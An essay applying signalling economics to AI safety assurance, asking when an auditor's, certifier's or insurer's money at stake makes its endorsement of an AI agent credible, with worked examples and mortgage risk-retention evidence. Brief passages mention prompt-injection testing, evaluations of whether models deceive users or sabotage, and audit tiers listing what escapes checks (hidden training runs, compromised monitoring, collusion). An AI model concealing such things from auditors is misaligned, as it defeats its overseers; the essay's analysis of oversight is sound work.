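# When a Validator's Financial Exposure Makes Its Endorsement of an AI Safety Claim Credible

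## AI safety claims and the outsiders who vouch for them

An AI safety claim is a statement by an AI system's developer or deployer that the system will not cause a specified kind of harm, or that specified safeguards exist and work. People outside the company can seldom check such a claim themselves, so they look to auditors, certifiers, insurers and other third parties who examine it and say publicly whether it is true. These third parties differ in how much money they lose when a claim they vouched for turns out to be false, and some lose very little.

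Suppose a retailer is about to buy an AI agent for customer service. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself, such as looking up orders, issuing refunds and changing addresses. To do this, it needs access to customer records, which its maker says it will not leak. The retailer also receives a certificate from an outside company that has examined the agent.

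Such certificates are already on the market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents under a standard named AIUC-1 and also arranges insurance for them. UiPath, which sells office automation software, obtained the certificate in March 2026 after an assessment by the audit firm Schellman that included data protection, according to TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026). BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced its own in November, as Bramwell reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Sensiba, another audit firm that assesses agents for AIUC-1, describes tests for data leakage, invented answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. AIUC issues the certificate after the audit firm sends it a report. The certificate lasts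 twelve months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

The certificate covers less than the maker claimed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, assessors' checks on data include customer data policies, access controls and safeguards against leakage. An assessor who finds all of these in order has confirmed that safeguards exist and held up under test, but not the maker's stronger claim that the agent will not leak data.

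### Why the buyer cannot check

The company that makes an AI agent holds most of the evidence about its safety. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Trying out the product does not help much either. If an agent leaks a record once in every 10,000 conversations, a retailer that holds 300 trial conversations has about a 3% chance of seeing a leak. If the retailer then uses the agent for 100,000 conversations a year, it should expect ten leaks a year.

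Even if the maker handed over its test logs, the retailer would need someone who could judge whether the tests measured the right thing. That takes a specialist, partly because a system built from safe components can still be unsafe. A model that refuses to reveal personal data in a plain chat may reveal it once a developer connects it to a database, an email account and a second model.

A system can also depart from the version the auditors saw, even when the underlying model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". The maker may give the agent a new tool, loosen a filter, rewrite its standing instructions or route some customers to a cheaper model. Any of these changes can alter the risk, so a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the test may be misleading within weeks. Quarterly retesting reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Developers also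 run many variants at once, and the auditors may have been shown the best-behaved one.

So the retailer relies on a *validator*, a third party that examines a safety claim and says publicly whether it holds. The validator's public statement in favour of the claim is its *endorsement*. This may be a certificate, an audit opinion, a rating or an offer of insurance. An offer of insurance counts because an insurer that covers data leaks at an ordinary price has in effect judged how likely they are. *Exposure* is what the validator itself loses if a claim it endorsed proves false, after reinsurance, limits and exclusions, which the worked example below explains.

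Outsiders can easily overestimate a validator's financial exposure. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that a partner insurer carries the policies on agents that AIUC certifies, and that AIUC earns commission on those policies. Part of this is contingent commission, which rises or falls with the profit on the insurance. If a certified agent caused a leak, the partner would pay the claim, and AIUC would lose some commission and probably some reputation. A buyer who knows only that AIUC both certifies and insures agents might assume that AIUC would pay the claim itself.

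### Who the validators are

An **auditor** examines an organisation's records, practices and claims, and gives an opinion on whether they are accurate or meet a standard. The audited company normally pays. A financial auditor who signs off false accounts can lose lawsuits, clients and the licence to practise. AI auditors have less to fear so far. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that governments create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Researchers also define "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on a system's results, mostly after release, and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers how people built the system. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both.

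An **evaluator** measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. METR and Apollo Research are independent evaluators, and the UK AI Security Institute is a governmental one. Their funding comes from grants, public budgets and sometimes the developers. An evaluator that makes a mistake mainly risks its reputation, though it also needs the developer's goodwill to get access.

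A **certifier** charges applicants to check their product or company against a published standard, and issues a mark or certificate to those that pass. The usual model is Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods for more than a century. Manufacturers pay for its mark because buyers avoid products without one. A certifier that passes bad products risks the value of its mark and any accreditation it holds.

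A **rating agency** grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The large agencies normally charge the borrower for the rating. If the borrower defaults, investors bear the loss, and the agency suffers only if customers leave, courts award damages or regulators act.

An **insurer** charges the policyholder a fee and promises to pay for stated losses. It may never publish an opinion about safety, but under the contract it must pay as soon as a covered harm occurs, whereas an auditor or certifier loses money only if somebody sues it, penalises it or stops hiring it.

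All five can count as third parties and still have close financial ties to the developer. Kim and colleagues define "third party" as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An auditor whose largest client is the developer would meet that definition.

### Insurance terms, with a worked example

Suppose the maker of the retailer's agent buys insurance against claims arising from data leaks. The *premium*, or price of the cover, is $150,000 a year. The maker bears the first $250,000 of any loss, which is the *deductible*, and the insurer then pays up to the *policy limit* of $5 million. An *exclusion* is a kind of loss the policy doesn't cover, such as harm the maker caused on purpose. Exclusions can be very broad, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have excluded AI-related harms altogether.

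The agent now leaks the records of many customers, at a cost of $8 million. The maker pays the first $250,000, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the maker pays the remaining $2.75 million. The insurer has probably bought *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. If it passes 60% of each loss to a reinsurer, along with 60% of the premium, its own loss is $2 million.

Write H for the harm, D for the deductible, L for the limit and r for the share that goes to the reinsurer. For a covered loss larger than the deductible:

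exposure = (1 − r) × min(L, H − D)

Here the insurer's loss is 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million, which is a quarter of the harm. It would have been zero if an exclusion had applied. A headline such as "insured for $5 million" is therefore a poor guide to how much the insurer has at stake. Harm above the limit doesn't add to the insurer's loss, so a leak that cost $80 million would still cost it $2 million.

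*Adverse selection* arises in insurance because the maker of an AI agent knows more about it than the insurer does. If the insurer charges every maker the same average premium, the cover is a bargain for makers with leaky agents and poor value for those with sound ones. The careful makers drop out, the average risk rises, and the premium has to rise with it. Brundage and colleagues see the same pattern in the market for AI itself, where cautious developers spend more on safety than less cautious ones who make similar claims. An insurer can reduce adverse selection by inspecting each agent before quoting a price, and an offer of insurance is informative about a particular agent only if the insurer does something like this.

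*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A maker with full cover has less reason to spend money on preventing leaks, and the deductible exists partly to counter this. Similarly, an insurer that has passed most of its losses to a reinsurer can have less reason to inspect.

### The question

A validator may stand to lose money if a safety claim it endorses proves false. When does that exposure give other people a reason to believe the endorsement, and when do fees, shared interests or losses that hit many insurance policies at once take that reason away? The relevant comparison is between two validators with the same skill and evidence, only one of which is exposed. Exposure deserves credit only where it would make the validator refuse to endorse an unsafe system that it would otherwise have endorsed.

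A validator may also be credible because it is competent, has seen the evidence, or is independent of the company it judges. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not insure the models they test, but their pre-release tests have found problems that developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues report. That record gives some reason to listen to them.

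Financial exposure cannot replace expertise, access to evidence or independence. An insurer with $2 million at stake that cannot tell a leaky agent from a sound one will charge both makers the same price or turn both away, and the retailer learns nothing from either response. Having money at stake does give a validator a motive to hire experts and insist on seeing the logs, but the developer can refuse to share them, and no one yet has a good enough method for testing some claims. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews. Such a firm might well lose money over a bad report, but it would also have a motive to defend its own work.

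### How outsiders assess frontier AI in 2026

The retailer's agent probably runs on a model from one of a handful of large developers, and what people know about that model limits how good any check on the agent can be. *Frontier AI* usually means the most capable general-purpose systems; Brundage and colleagues include systems up to a year behind the best. Their December 2025 survey of the field found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Contracts were mostly confidential and written case by case. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system without letting evaluators examine it again. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used.

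The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading how much confidence an audit can support. The costs and dates below are its January 2026 estimates, and its authors consider the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What can still escape the auditors | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
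| AAL-2, moderate | Months; extensive internal documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision, continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
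| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. The paper's example of a finding at this level is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That is useful to know, but it is a much weaker claim than "the system is safe". Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

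The levels grade evidence, access and, to a degree, independence. From AAL-3 upward, for example, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. None of the four descriptions specifies how much the auditor should lose for a wrong conclusion, although the paper elsewhere names liability as one way to keep auditors rigorous. Several of the paper's dozens of authors work for organizations with an interest in the outcome, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC.

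Demand for such audits is about to grow. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. As Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep this promise before its auditor had examined anything.

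Desai, who runs Schellman and so sells such assessments, objects that the accord does not define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. If Desai is right, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, one with three weeks of queries at AAL-1 and the other with years of full access at AAL-3.

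## When a costly endorsement carries information

The idea that a cost can make a statement believable comes from the economics of *signalling*, the study of how people can convince others of what they privately know. In the standard case, which Spence (1973) worked out in *Job Market Signaling*, employers can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be.

In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2. Education doesn't change anyone's output. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the requirement nets 2 − y, which is less than 1 if y is above 1. A more productive worker who meets it nets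 2 − y/2, which is more than 1 if y is below 2. So with any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and employers who took education as a sign of productivity are right. Economists call this a *separating* outcome.

An education requirement can separate the two groups only if education costs them different amounts. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the productive workers more without making the signal more informative, because the workers are sorted the same way.

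Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone acquires a signal that carries no information. Suppose half the workers belong to each group, and employers pay 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Both groups study, because even the less productive workers are left with 1.1 after the cost of their education. A safety certificate that every maker of AI agents buys because customers expect one could be equally uninformative.

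A signal can also come in degrees. Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, considered an entrepreneur who knows what a project is worth and wants outside investors to help fund it. Anyone can call a project excellent, so investors look at the share the entrepreneur keeps. Even an entrepreneur with a good project would rather spread the money over many investments, so only one who expects the project to do well will keep a large share. In the paper's worked case, the amount by which investors value the project above its cost is proportional to −ln(1 − a) − a, where a is the share the entrepreneur keeps. That expression is about 0.02 for a share of 20%, 0.19 for 50% and 0.81 for 80%.

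Leland and Pyle end with some preliminary thoughts on people who sell information, which is close to what validators do. Adverse selection drives careful sellers out of this market too, because buyers pay the same average price for good and bad information. They suggest that the seller buy and hold the assets it has judged, with its organisers' own money invested in the business. An insurer that inspects an AI agent and then covers its losses does something similar, although shares, unlike an insurance policy, also gain value when a project sells well.

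### Money already spent and money at risk

A validator can bear two kinds of cost. A *sunk cost* is money that is gone whatever happens, such as the price of a laboratory or an advertising campaign. A *bond* is money the validator loses only if the claim it endorsed fails. *No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000) sorts sellers' signals of product quality the same way, treating advertising as a sunk cost and warranties as a bond. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applies the distinction to governments, which can sink costs by mobilising troops or tie their own hands by making a public commitment that their voters would punish them for breaking.

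A sunk cost is informative only if a bad seller could not earn it back. According to a LibreTexts textbook account of Kirmani and Rao's scheme, a company recovers its advertising budget through repeat sales, which come only if the product is good. This works well for food, because customers find out quickly, but less well for AI safety, where a careless validator with an impressive laboratory might collect fees for years before anything went wrong. Similarly, the fee a maker pays for an assessment is a poor signal because makers of safe and unsafe agents pay the same amount.

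A bond costs a validator less if it endorses only safe systems, because those systems seldom fail and it seldom has to pay. It still has to pay sometimes, since even a system that is safe by any reasonable standard can fail. It must also keep money available for those payments, which has a cost of its own.

People do not always respond to such costs as the theory would suggest. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on signals between states and found that sunk costs and contingent costs raised credibility more than free statements did only when the costs were large. Money paid at the start that the sender could recover by keeping its word raised credibility even when the amount was small. For a validator, the nearest equivalent would be a deposit that a third party holds and returns if no failure appears. However, the experiments measured what people believed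 about threats and promises, and people may respond differently to a data leak.

### The separating condition

Suppose a validator earns a fee F if it endorses a system and nothing if it refuses. The system fails with probability p. If it fails, there is a probability q that someone traces the failure to the endorsement and makes the validator pay D. (D stood for the deductible in the insurance example; here it is the validator's exposure.) The expected payout is p × q × D, so a validator that cares only about money endorses when

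F > p·q·D

Write p_s for the failure probability of a safe system and p_u for the higher one of an unsafe system. The validator endorses the safe system and refuses the unsafe one when

p_s·q·D < F < p_u·q·D

This is the *separating condition*. The fee is large enough to make endorsing a safe system worthwhile (left) but too small to make up for the risk of endorsing an unsafe one (right).

Suppose that 30% of the systems submitted are unsafe, that safe systems fail 1% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time, and that the validator can tell them apart. It charges $200,000 per endorsement and loses $10 million if an endorsed system's failure is traced to it, which happens with half of failures. Endorsing a safe system then costs it an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $50,000, while endorsing an unsafe one costs $500,000. The fee covers the first cost but not the second, so the validator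 endorses only safe systems.

A buyer who chose at random from all submitted systems would face a failure rate of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. Among endorsed systems the rate is 1%. The endorsement is therefore informative, and the buyer could work this out from the validator's incentives without seeing any test results. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the fee stays at $200,000.

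| Setting | Expected payout, safe system | Expected payout, unsafe system | What the validator endorses | Failure rate among endorsed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = $10 million, q = 0.5 | $50,000 | $500,000 | Safe systems only | 1% |
| D = $10 million, q = 0.05 | $5,000 | $50,000 | Everything | 3.7% |
| D = $50 million, q = 0.5 | $250,000 | $2.5 million | Nothing | No endorsed systems |

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much the validator would pay to find out which systems are safe. If it endorsed every applicant without looking, it would take in $200,000 per applicant and pay out $185,000 on average, leaving $15,000. With a perfect inspection, it would earn $150,000 on each safe system and turn the others away, for an average of $105,000 per applicant. The inspection is therefore worth up to $90,000. If it cost more than that, the validator would do better to endorse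 blindly, and its exposure would no longer protect anybody.

That is a constraint for frontier AI, where Brundage and colleagues put the cost of even the most limited audit at $300,000 or more. A validator with the exposure in this example would not pay for one with its own money. If both the fee and the payout were ten times larger, an inspection would be worth up to $900,000 to the validator.

When q falls to 0.05, endorsing an unsafe system costs the validator only $50,000 on average, so it endorses everything. An inspection is worth nothing to it because no result would change its decision. The validator could still advertise that it has $10 million at stake. With this fee and payout, it refuses unsafe systems only when q is above 0.2.

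Too much exposure is also a problem. At $50 million, endorsing even a safe system would cost the validator more than its fee on average, so it turns everyone away, and its refusals don't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Blanket exclusions of AI from insurance policies have the same effect. The validator could raise its fee above $250,000, but only if makers of safe systems were willing to pay that much.

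Sometimes no available level of exposure makes an endorsement informative. Spence supposed that people could get only one or three units of education, and found that one was too little to separate the groups and three was too much. If insurers offered only $3 million and $50 million of cover at this fee, a validator would endorse every claim with the smaller exposure and none with the larger.

In the example, the validator's exposure D must be more than 20 times its fee F to keep unsafe systems out and less than 200 times F to let safe ones in. At a fee of $200,000, D must therefore be between $4 million and $40 million. The cost of inspection narrows this range. If each inspection costs $60,000, the validator will pay for it only when D is between about $8 million and $23 million. Below that range it prefers to endorse without inspecting, and above it the validator prefers to turn down the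 work.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies a similar condition to networks where AI agent providers advertise what their agents can do. A false claim must cost more to maintain than it earns, and honest providers must still be able to afford the checks.

A costly endorsement can stop carrying information when the endorser passes the risk to someone else. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models professionals who promise to compensate clients if an AI tool makes an error and they fail to catch it. A competent professional expects to pay less often than an impostor, so the promise can help clients tell them apart. If an insurer takes over the promise and charges both the same premium, the part it covers costs both the same. If the professional keeps none of the risk and the insurer does not inspect, the whole promise costs both the same, so clients learn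 nothing from it.

The validator in the worked example could end up in the same position. Suppose it passes 90% of its $10 million exposure to a reinsurer for a flat $45,000, which is the average loss on that share for safe systems. Endorsing a safe system now costs the validator an average of $50,000 in total, and endorsing an unsafe one costs $95,000. Both are well below the fee, so it endorses everything. The reinsurer would lose money and eventually respond, perhaps by raising its price for everyone. In Bauer's model, an insurer that inspects and charges accordingly restores the difference in cost between endorsing safe and unsafe systems.

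### What a price adds to a yes

A yes-or-no endorsement shows only whether the system's failure probability is above or below a threshold. In the worked example, the threshold is 4%, where the expected payout equals the fee, so a buyer cannot tell a system that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3.9% of the time.

An insurance premium can be more precise. The maker of the retailer's agent pays $150,000 a year for up to $5 million of cover. If a third of the premium goes to expenses and profit, $100,000 is left for claims, enough to pay the full $5 million once every 50 years. The insurer therefore seems to think a leak that large has at most a 2% chance of happening in a given year. If another maker pays $600,000 for the same cover, the same calculation gives 8%. A retailer who knows only that both makers are insured can't see this difference.

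To read a premium this way, the retailer needs to know the policy's limit, deductible and exclusions. An insurer may also charge too little for a while to win customers. And the price has to vary with the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that nuclear insurers have long let premiums differ by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and recommends that AI insurers aim for the same. Even a 40% difference would greatly understate a tenfold difference in risk like the one in the example.

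Publishing the price could also make other signals unnecessary. Bauer points out that insurance terms leak through tenders and procurement documents. Once clients know enough about what the insurer found, they have less reason to pay for a professional's own pledge.

### Certifiers that reveal little, and certifiers that take bribes

So far the validator has chosen only between endorsing and refusing, but in practice certifiers also choose how much to reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier without competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

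A simple example shows why sellers pay for certificates that carry so little information. Suppose product values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each seller knows the value of its own product, and buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worth 0. A certifier could then charge almost 0.5 for a certificate and give one to every seller that pays. Every seller would buy one rather than have its product assumed worthless, so buyers would pay 0.5 for a certified product, which is the average value, and would learn nothing from the certificate even though the certifier had not lied.

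Exposure does not solve this problem. A certifier that promises very little can put up a large bond with little risk, because its claim will almost never prove false. Certifying that "this company has a data protection policy" is much less risky than certifying that "this agent will not leak data". A buyer should therefore examine what the certifier is claiming before considering how much money backs it.

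Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But a vague certificate doesn't always mean the certifier is acting in its own interest. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) note in *Coarse Grades* that Underwriters Laboratories and similar certifiers typically keep exact test results confidential. They argue that even a certifier that wants to inform the public as fully as possible may do better to group weaker products together, because the makers of those products might otherwise not seek certification.

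Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, reach a similar result for sellers who do not yet know the quality of their products. They contrast Energy Star, a simple energy-efficiency label that covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, with credit ratings, which have around 20 grades and cover only about half of US municipal bonds. Dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the theory but doesn't really test it. It does suggest that publishing exact prices for AI risk has a drawback when insurance is voluntary, because makers who expect a high price can go uninsured.

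Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studied a certifier that can take a bribe to give a poor product the top grade. The threat includes certifiers that skip the work. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease.

In Strausz's model a new producer arrives in each period with a product worth between 0 and 1. Buyers discover the true quality after using it, and if the certifier has lied they never trust it again. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe against all its future income. With a fee f, a producer who would otherwise have gone without a certificate will pay a bribe of up to 1 − f. An honest certifier attracts a share 1 − 2f of producers, and earns f on each of them if inspection costs nothing. If bribes are as good as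 cash, honesty pays when

d ≥ (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + f(1 − 2f)]

where d is the value the certifier places today on 1 unit of income in the next period. If d is 0.9, the fee has to be at least 0.13, even though the inspection is free. At a lower fee the certifier's future is not worth protecting.

Strausz also found that an honest certifier may have to charge more than an ordinary monopolist would. With free inspection and cash bribes, this holds only when d is between about 0.854 and 0.857, so the more general lesson is that honest certification cannot be very cheap.

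This is compatible with the separating condition, in which a higher fee makes it more tempting to endorse an unsafe system, because the two involve different fees. In the separating condition, the fee comes from the maker now asking for an endorsement, and the validator loses it by refusing. In Strausz's model, the certifier is disciplined by the fees that other makers will pay in future, which it loses if it is caught lying. A validator with one very large client is therefore tempted by that client's fee and has little future income from other makers to lose.

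The two theories of certifiers also differ on competition. In Lizzeri's, competition can lead certifiers to reveal more information. Strausz's theory favors a single certifier, because sharing the market leaves each one with fewer future customers and therefore less to lose, so honest certification is cheapest when one certifier does all of it. The two theories are awkwardly connected because, as Pollrich and Wagner note in *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificate reveals nothing.

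### Whether the premises hold

In the worked example, the validator can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. If its tests instead passed every safe system but caught only half of the unsafe ones, the failure rate among endorsed systems would rise from 1% to 2.6%, and the inspection would be worth $45,000 to the validator instead of $90,000. If its tests were no better than chance, it would endorse every system or none, depending on the fee.

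Makers can make endorsements less informative by shopping around for a validator. If three validators each miss half of the unsafe systems, independently of one another, and a rejected maker can try the next without disclosing the rejection, about 88% of unsafe systems end up with an endorsement. The failure rate among endorsed systems is then almost 3.5%, close to the 3.7% rate with no validators. Publishing rejections would help, and *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) examines whether certifiers should publish them.

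Validators may not be able to judge AI systems well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that insurers will find it hard to price the risk of an individual frontier AI company, and that a government agency would struggle too. It suggests that insurers can instead make cover conditional on good practice, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication. Like the AIUC-1 certificate, an offer of insurance on those terms would show that safeguards exist, but not that the system is safe.

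*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) argues that a validator's AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it examines if both are built on the same model. The paper cites research by Goel and colleagues in which AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. A larger bond would give the validator a reason to look for a different checker, but it would not reveal the shared errors.

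The second premise is that failures are discovered. Strausz assumes that buyers always learn the truth after using the product, but a leak by an AI agent has to be discovered and traced to the agent before the validator can be made to pay. Suppose 70% of leaks are discovered, investigators trace 60% of those to the agent, and half of the traced cases end with the validator paying. Then q is 0.21, barely above the 0.2 needed in the worked example. If one in five of these cases surfaced too late for a claim, q would drop to about 0.17 and the validator would go back to endorsing everything.

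Exposure can reduce q. A validator with $10 million at stake has a reason to look hard for faults before it endorses a system, but afterwards it has a reason to dispute that a failure occurred or that the endorsement covered it. The bond works much better if someone else decides whether the validator must pay.

Finally, the audience must be able to see the exposure. Employers in Spence's model can see an applicant's education, and Leland and Pyle's investors know what share the owner has kept because disclosure rules require it. No such rule requires anyone to tell the retailer how much of a policy the insurer has passed on, or which company would pay a claim on an agent that AIUC has certified.

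The validator's behaviour depends on what it would actually lose, but the retailer's trust depends on what the validator appears to have at stake. A validator with a large hidden exposure may therefore be careful without earning any trust for it. If a validator only appears exposed, the retailer will trust it whether or not it is careful, and the validator has a strong incentive not to correct that impression.

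## Forms of exposure: what a validator can lose

The separating condition represents a validator's exposure as a single number, D, but a validator can lose money in several ways. Two validators that each advertise $10 million at stake may have different incentives to be careful. Those incentives depend on how large the potential loss is relative to the fee, how soon it would come, who can see it, and whether the validator can get rid of the exposure after endorsing. The table compares the main forms of exposure for a validator that charges $200,000.

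| What the validator can lose | Size beside the fee | When it falls due | Who can see it | Can the validator shed it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims paid from its own capital | Often tens of times the fee | At settlement, months or years after the harm | The policyholder sees the limit; outsiders seldom do | Yes, by buying reinsurance |
| Claims shared with a reinsurer | Only the share it kept | At settlement | The insurer and the reinsurer | Yes, by passing on more |
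| A posted bond or stake | Whatever the contract sets | When someone rules that the endorsement failed | Anyone, if the holder publishes the balance | Not before the release date, unless it hedges elsewhere |
| Contingent commission | Often less than the fee | When the insurer works out its profit for the year | The parties to a private contract | Rarely, but one large claim can wipe it out |
| Reputation | From nothing to many years' profit | Gradually, once customers hear of the failure | Nobody can measure it directly | Yes, if the owners sell up or start again under a new name |

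### Claims paid from capital

An insurer that keeps a whole risk has the simplest exposure. The insurer of the retailer's agent collects $150,000 a year and may have to pay $5 million, about 33 times as much.

Reinsurance removes the insurer's reason to refuse unsafe clients only under some terms. Suppose the validator in the worked example is an insurer that charges $200,000, may have to pay $10 million, and passes 90% of the premium and 90% of every claim to a reinsurer. It keeps $20,000 of the premium and expects to pay $5,000 on a safe client and $50,000 on an unsafe one, so it still wants only the safe client.

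However, an inspection still costs the same, and the insurer now gets only a tenth of the benefit. The most it would pay to find out which clients are safe drops from $90,000 to $9,000. If an inspection costs $50,000, the insurer does better to skip it and accept everyone.

Reinsurers also commonly pay the insurer a commission for bringing them business. A commission of 30% of the premium passed on adds $54,000, which the insurer keeps whether or not the client's agent leaks. An unsafe client now brings in $74,000 against an expected loss of $50,000, so the insurer accepts it even knowing the agent is unsafe. A commission that falls as claims rise would restore some of the insurer's caution. A retailer would have to read the reinsurance contract to know which of these insurers it was relying on.

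### What happened when mortgage sellers kept some of the risk

The mortgage market offers good evidence on whether parties that keep a risk take more care. In a securitisation, a *sponsor* pools loans and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The sponsor often initially keeps the *equity tranche*, the bottom slice, which takes the first losses. Because a sponsor vouches for its own product, it resembles the maker of an AI agent more than an independent auditor, but like an auditor it must choose whether to check what it vouches for.

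Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, collected 234 American deals from 2001–02 and 2005, with about 500,000 loans, and followed the loans until the end of 2011. They predicted how many loans in each pool would fall behind on payments, using facts investors could see, such as credit scores. In pools with an above-median equity tranche, the delinquency rate was 1.8 percentage points lower than predicted, a modest difference given the average rate of 28%. The difference was concentrated in pools with many loans whose borrowers had documented neither income nor assets, which is where a sponsor's private knowledge should matter most. Investors also paid more for securities with the same credit rating when the equity tranche was larger.

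Those tranches were small, at 1.25% of the average deal, but they took the first losses. Begley and Purnanandam knew the tranches' size at sale but not how long the sponsors held them. Their result also fits Leland and Pyle's theory that sellers with good assets choose to keep more, so it doesn't show that forcing a careless sponsor to keep more would have improved its loans.

Demiroglu and James (2012), in *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?*, found lower default rates when the lender was affiliated with the sponsor. An early draft, *Works of Friction?* (2009), covers 526 deals from 2003 to 2007, all backed by loans that fell short of the usual standards, often for lack of documents. By August 2009, the pools had lost 2.1% of their original balance where a single lender was also the sponsor, and 4.4% where the sponsor had made none of the loans. Part of the gap arose because the unaffiliated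 deals held riskier loans, but a significant difference remained after adjusting for that.

Affiliation is an imperfect measure of exposure, because a lender that sponsors its own deal may also know its loans better. It may also expect to earn fees for collecting the payments, and those fees last longer if borrowers keep paying. Deals in which the sponsor was one of several lenders lost 4.3%, almost as much as deals with no affiliation, according to James (2010) in *Mortgage-Backed Securities*. James suggests that when there are many lenders, each is more tempted to rely on the others' checks, which is relevant to anyone who plans to hire several validators.

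Securities built on commercial mortgages come closer to the case of an outside validator. A specialist investor buys the bottom slice, the *B-piece*, and can ask the sponsor to remove loans it dislikes. This screening benefits the other investors. Before the financial crisis, B-piece buyers could sell their slices to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of repackaged debt, and the other investors could not see these sales. Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, found that the sales made the senior securities more likely to default. The whole effect came from slices sold to affiliated CDOs within twelve months of the deal.

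The result held when Ashcraft and colleagues accounted for the possibility that buyers simply sold the slices they already knew to be bad. To do this, they used differences in buyers' access to CDO funding that were unrelated to any one deal. A validator that expects to sell its exposure within a year has less reason to inspect carefully. A customer should therefore ask how long the validator must hold its exposure, as well as how large it is.

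After the 2008 financial crisis, American law set a minimum stake and a holding period. From December 2016, issuers of commercial mortgage securities had to keep 5% of each deal's market value or sell the bottom slice to an outside buyer, who had to hold it for five years. *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi, 2019) found that issuers in 2017 and 2018 chose the legal minimum in every case with available figures. Because the stakes were all the same size, investors could no longer learn anything from their size.

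Flynn and colleagues argue that investors could still learn from the form of the stake, because investors accepted lower yields on deals whose 5% stake consisted entirely of first losses. Furfine and Zborowski (2026) disagree in *Selling Risk Retention Bonds Signals Low Quality Collateral*. They point out that issuers in practice sell these first-loss slices, and find that the loans in such deals performed worse.

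A compulsory stake can still change behaviour. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, compared changes in loans affected by a risk retention rule with changes in a comparison group. After the rule, lenders lent less against each property's value and charged higher interest. By analogy, a law that made every AI validator post the same bond might make them all more careful, but a retailer could not use the size of the bond to choose between them.

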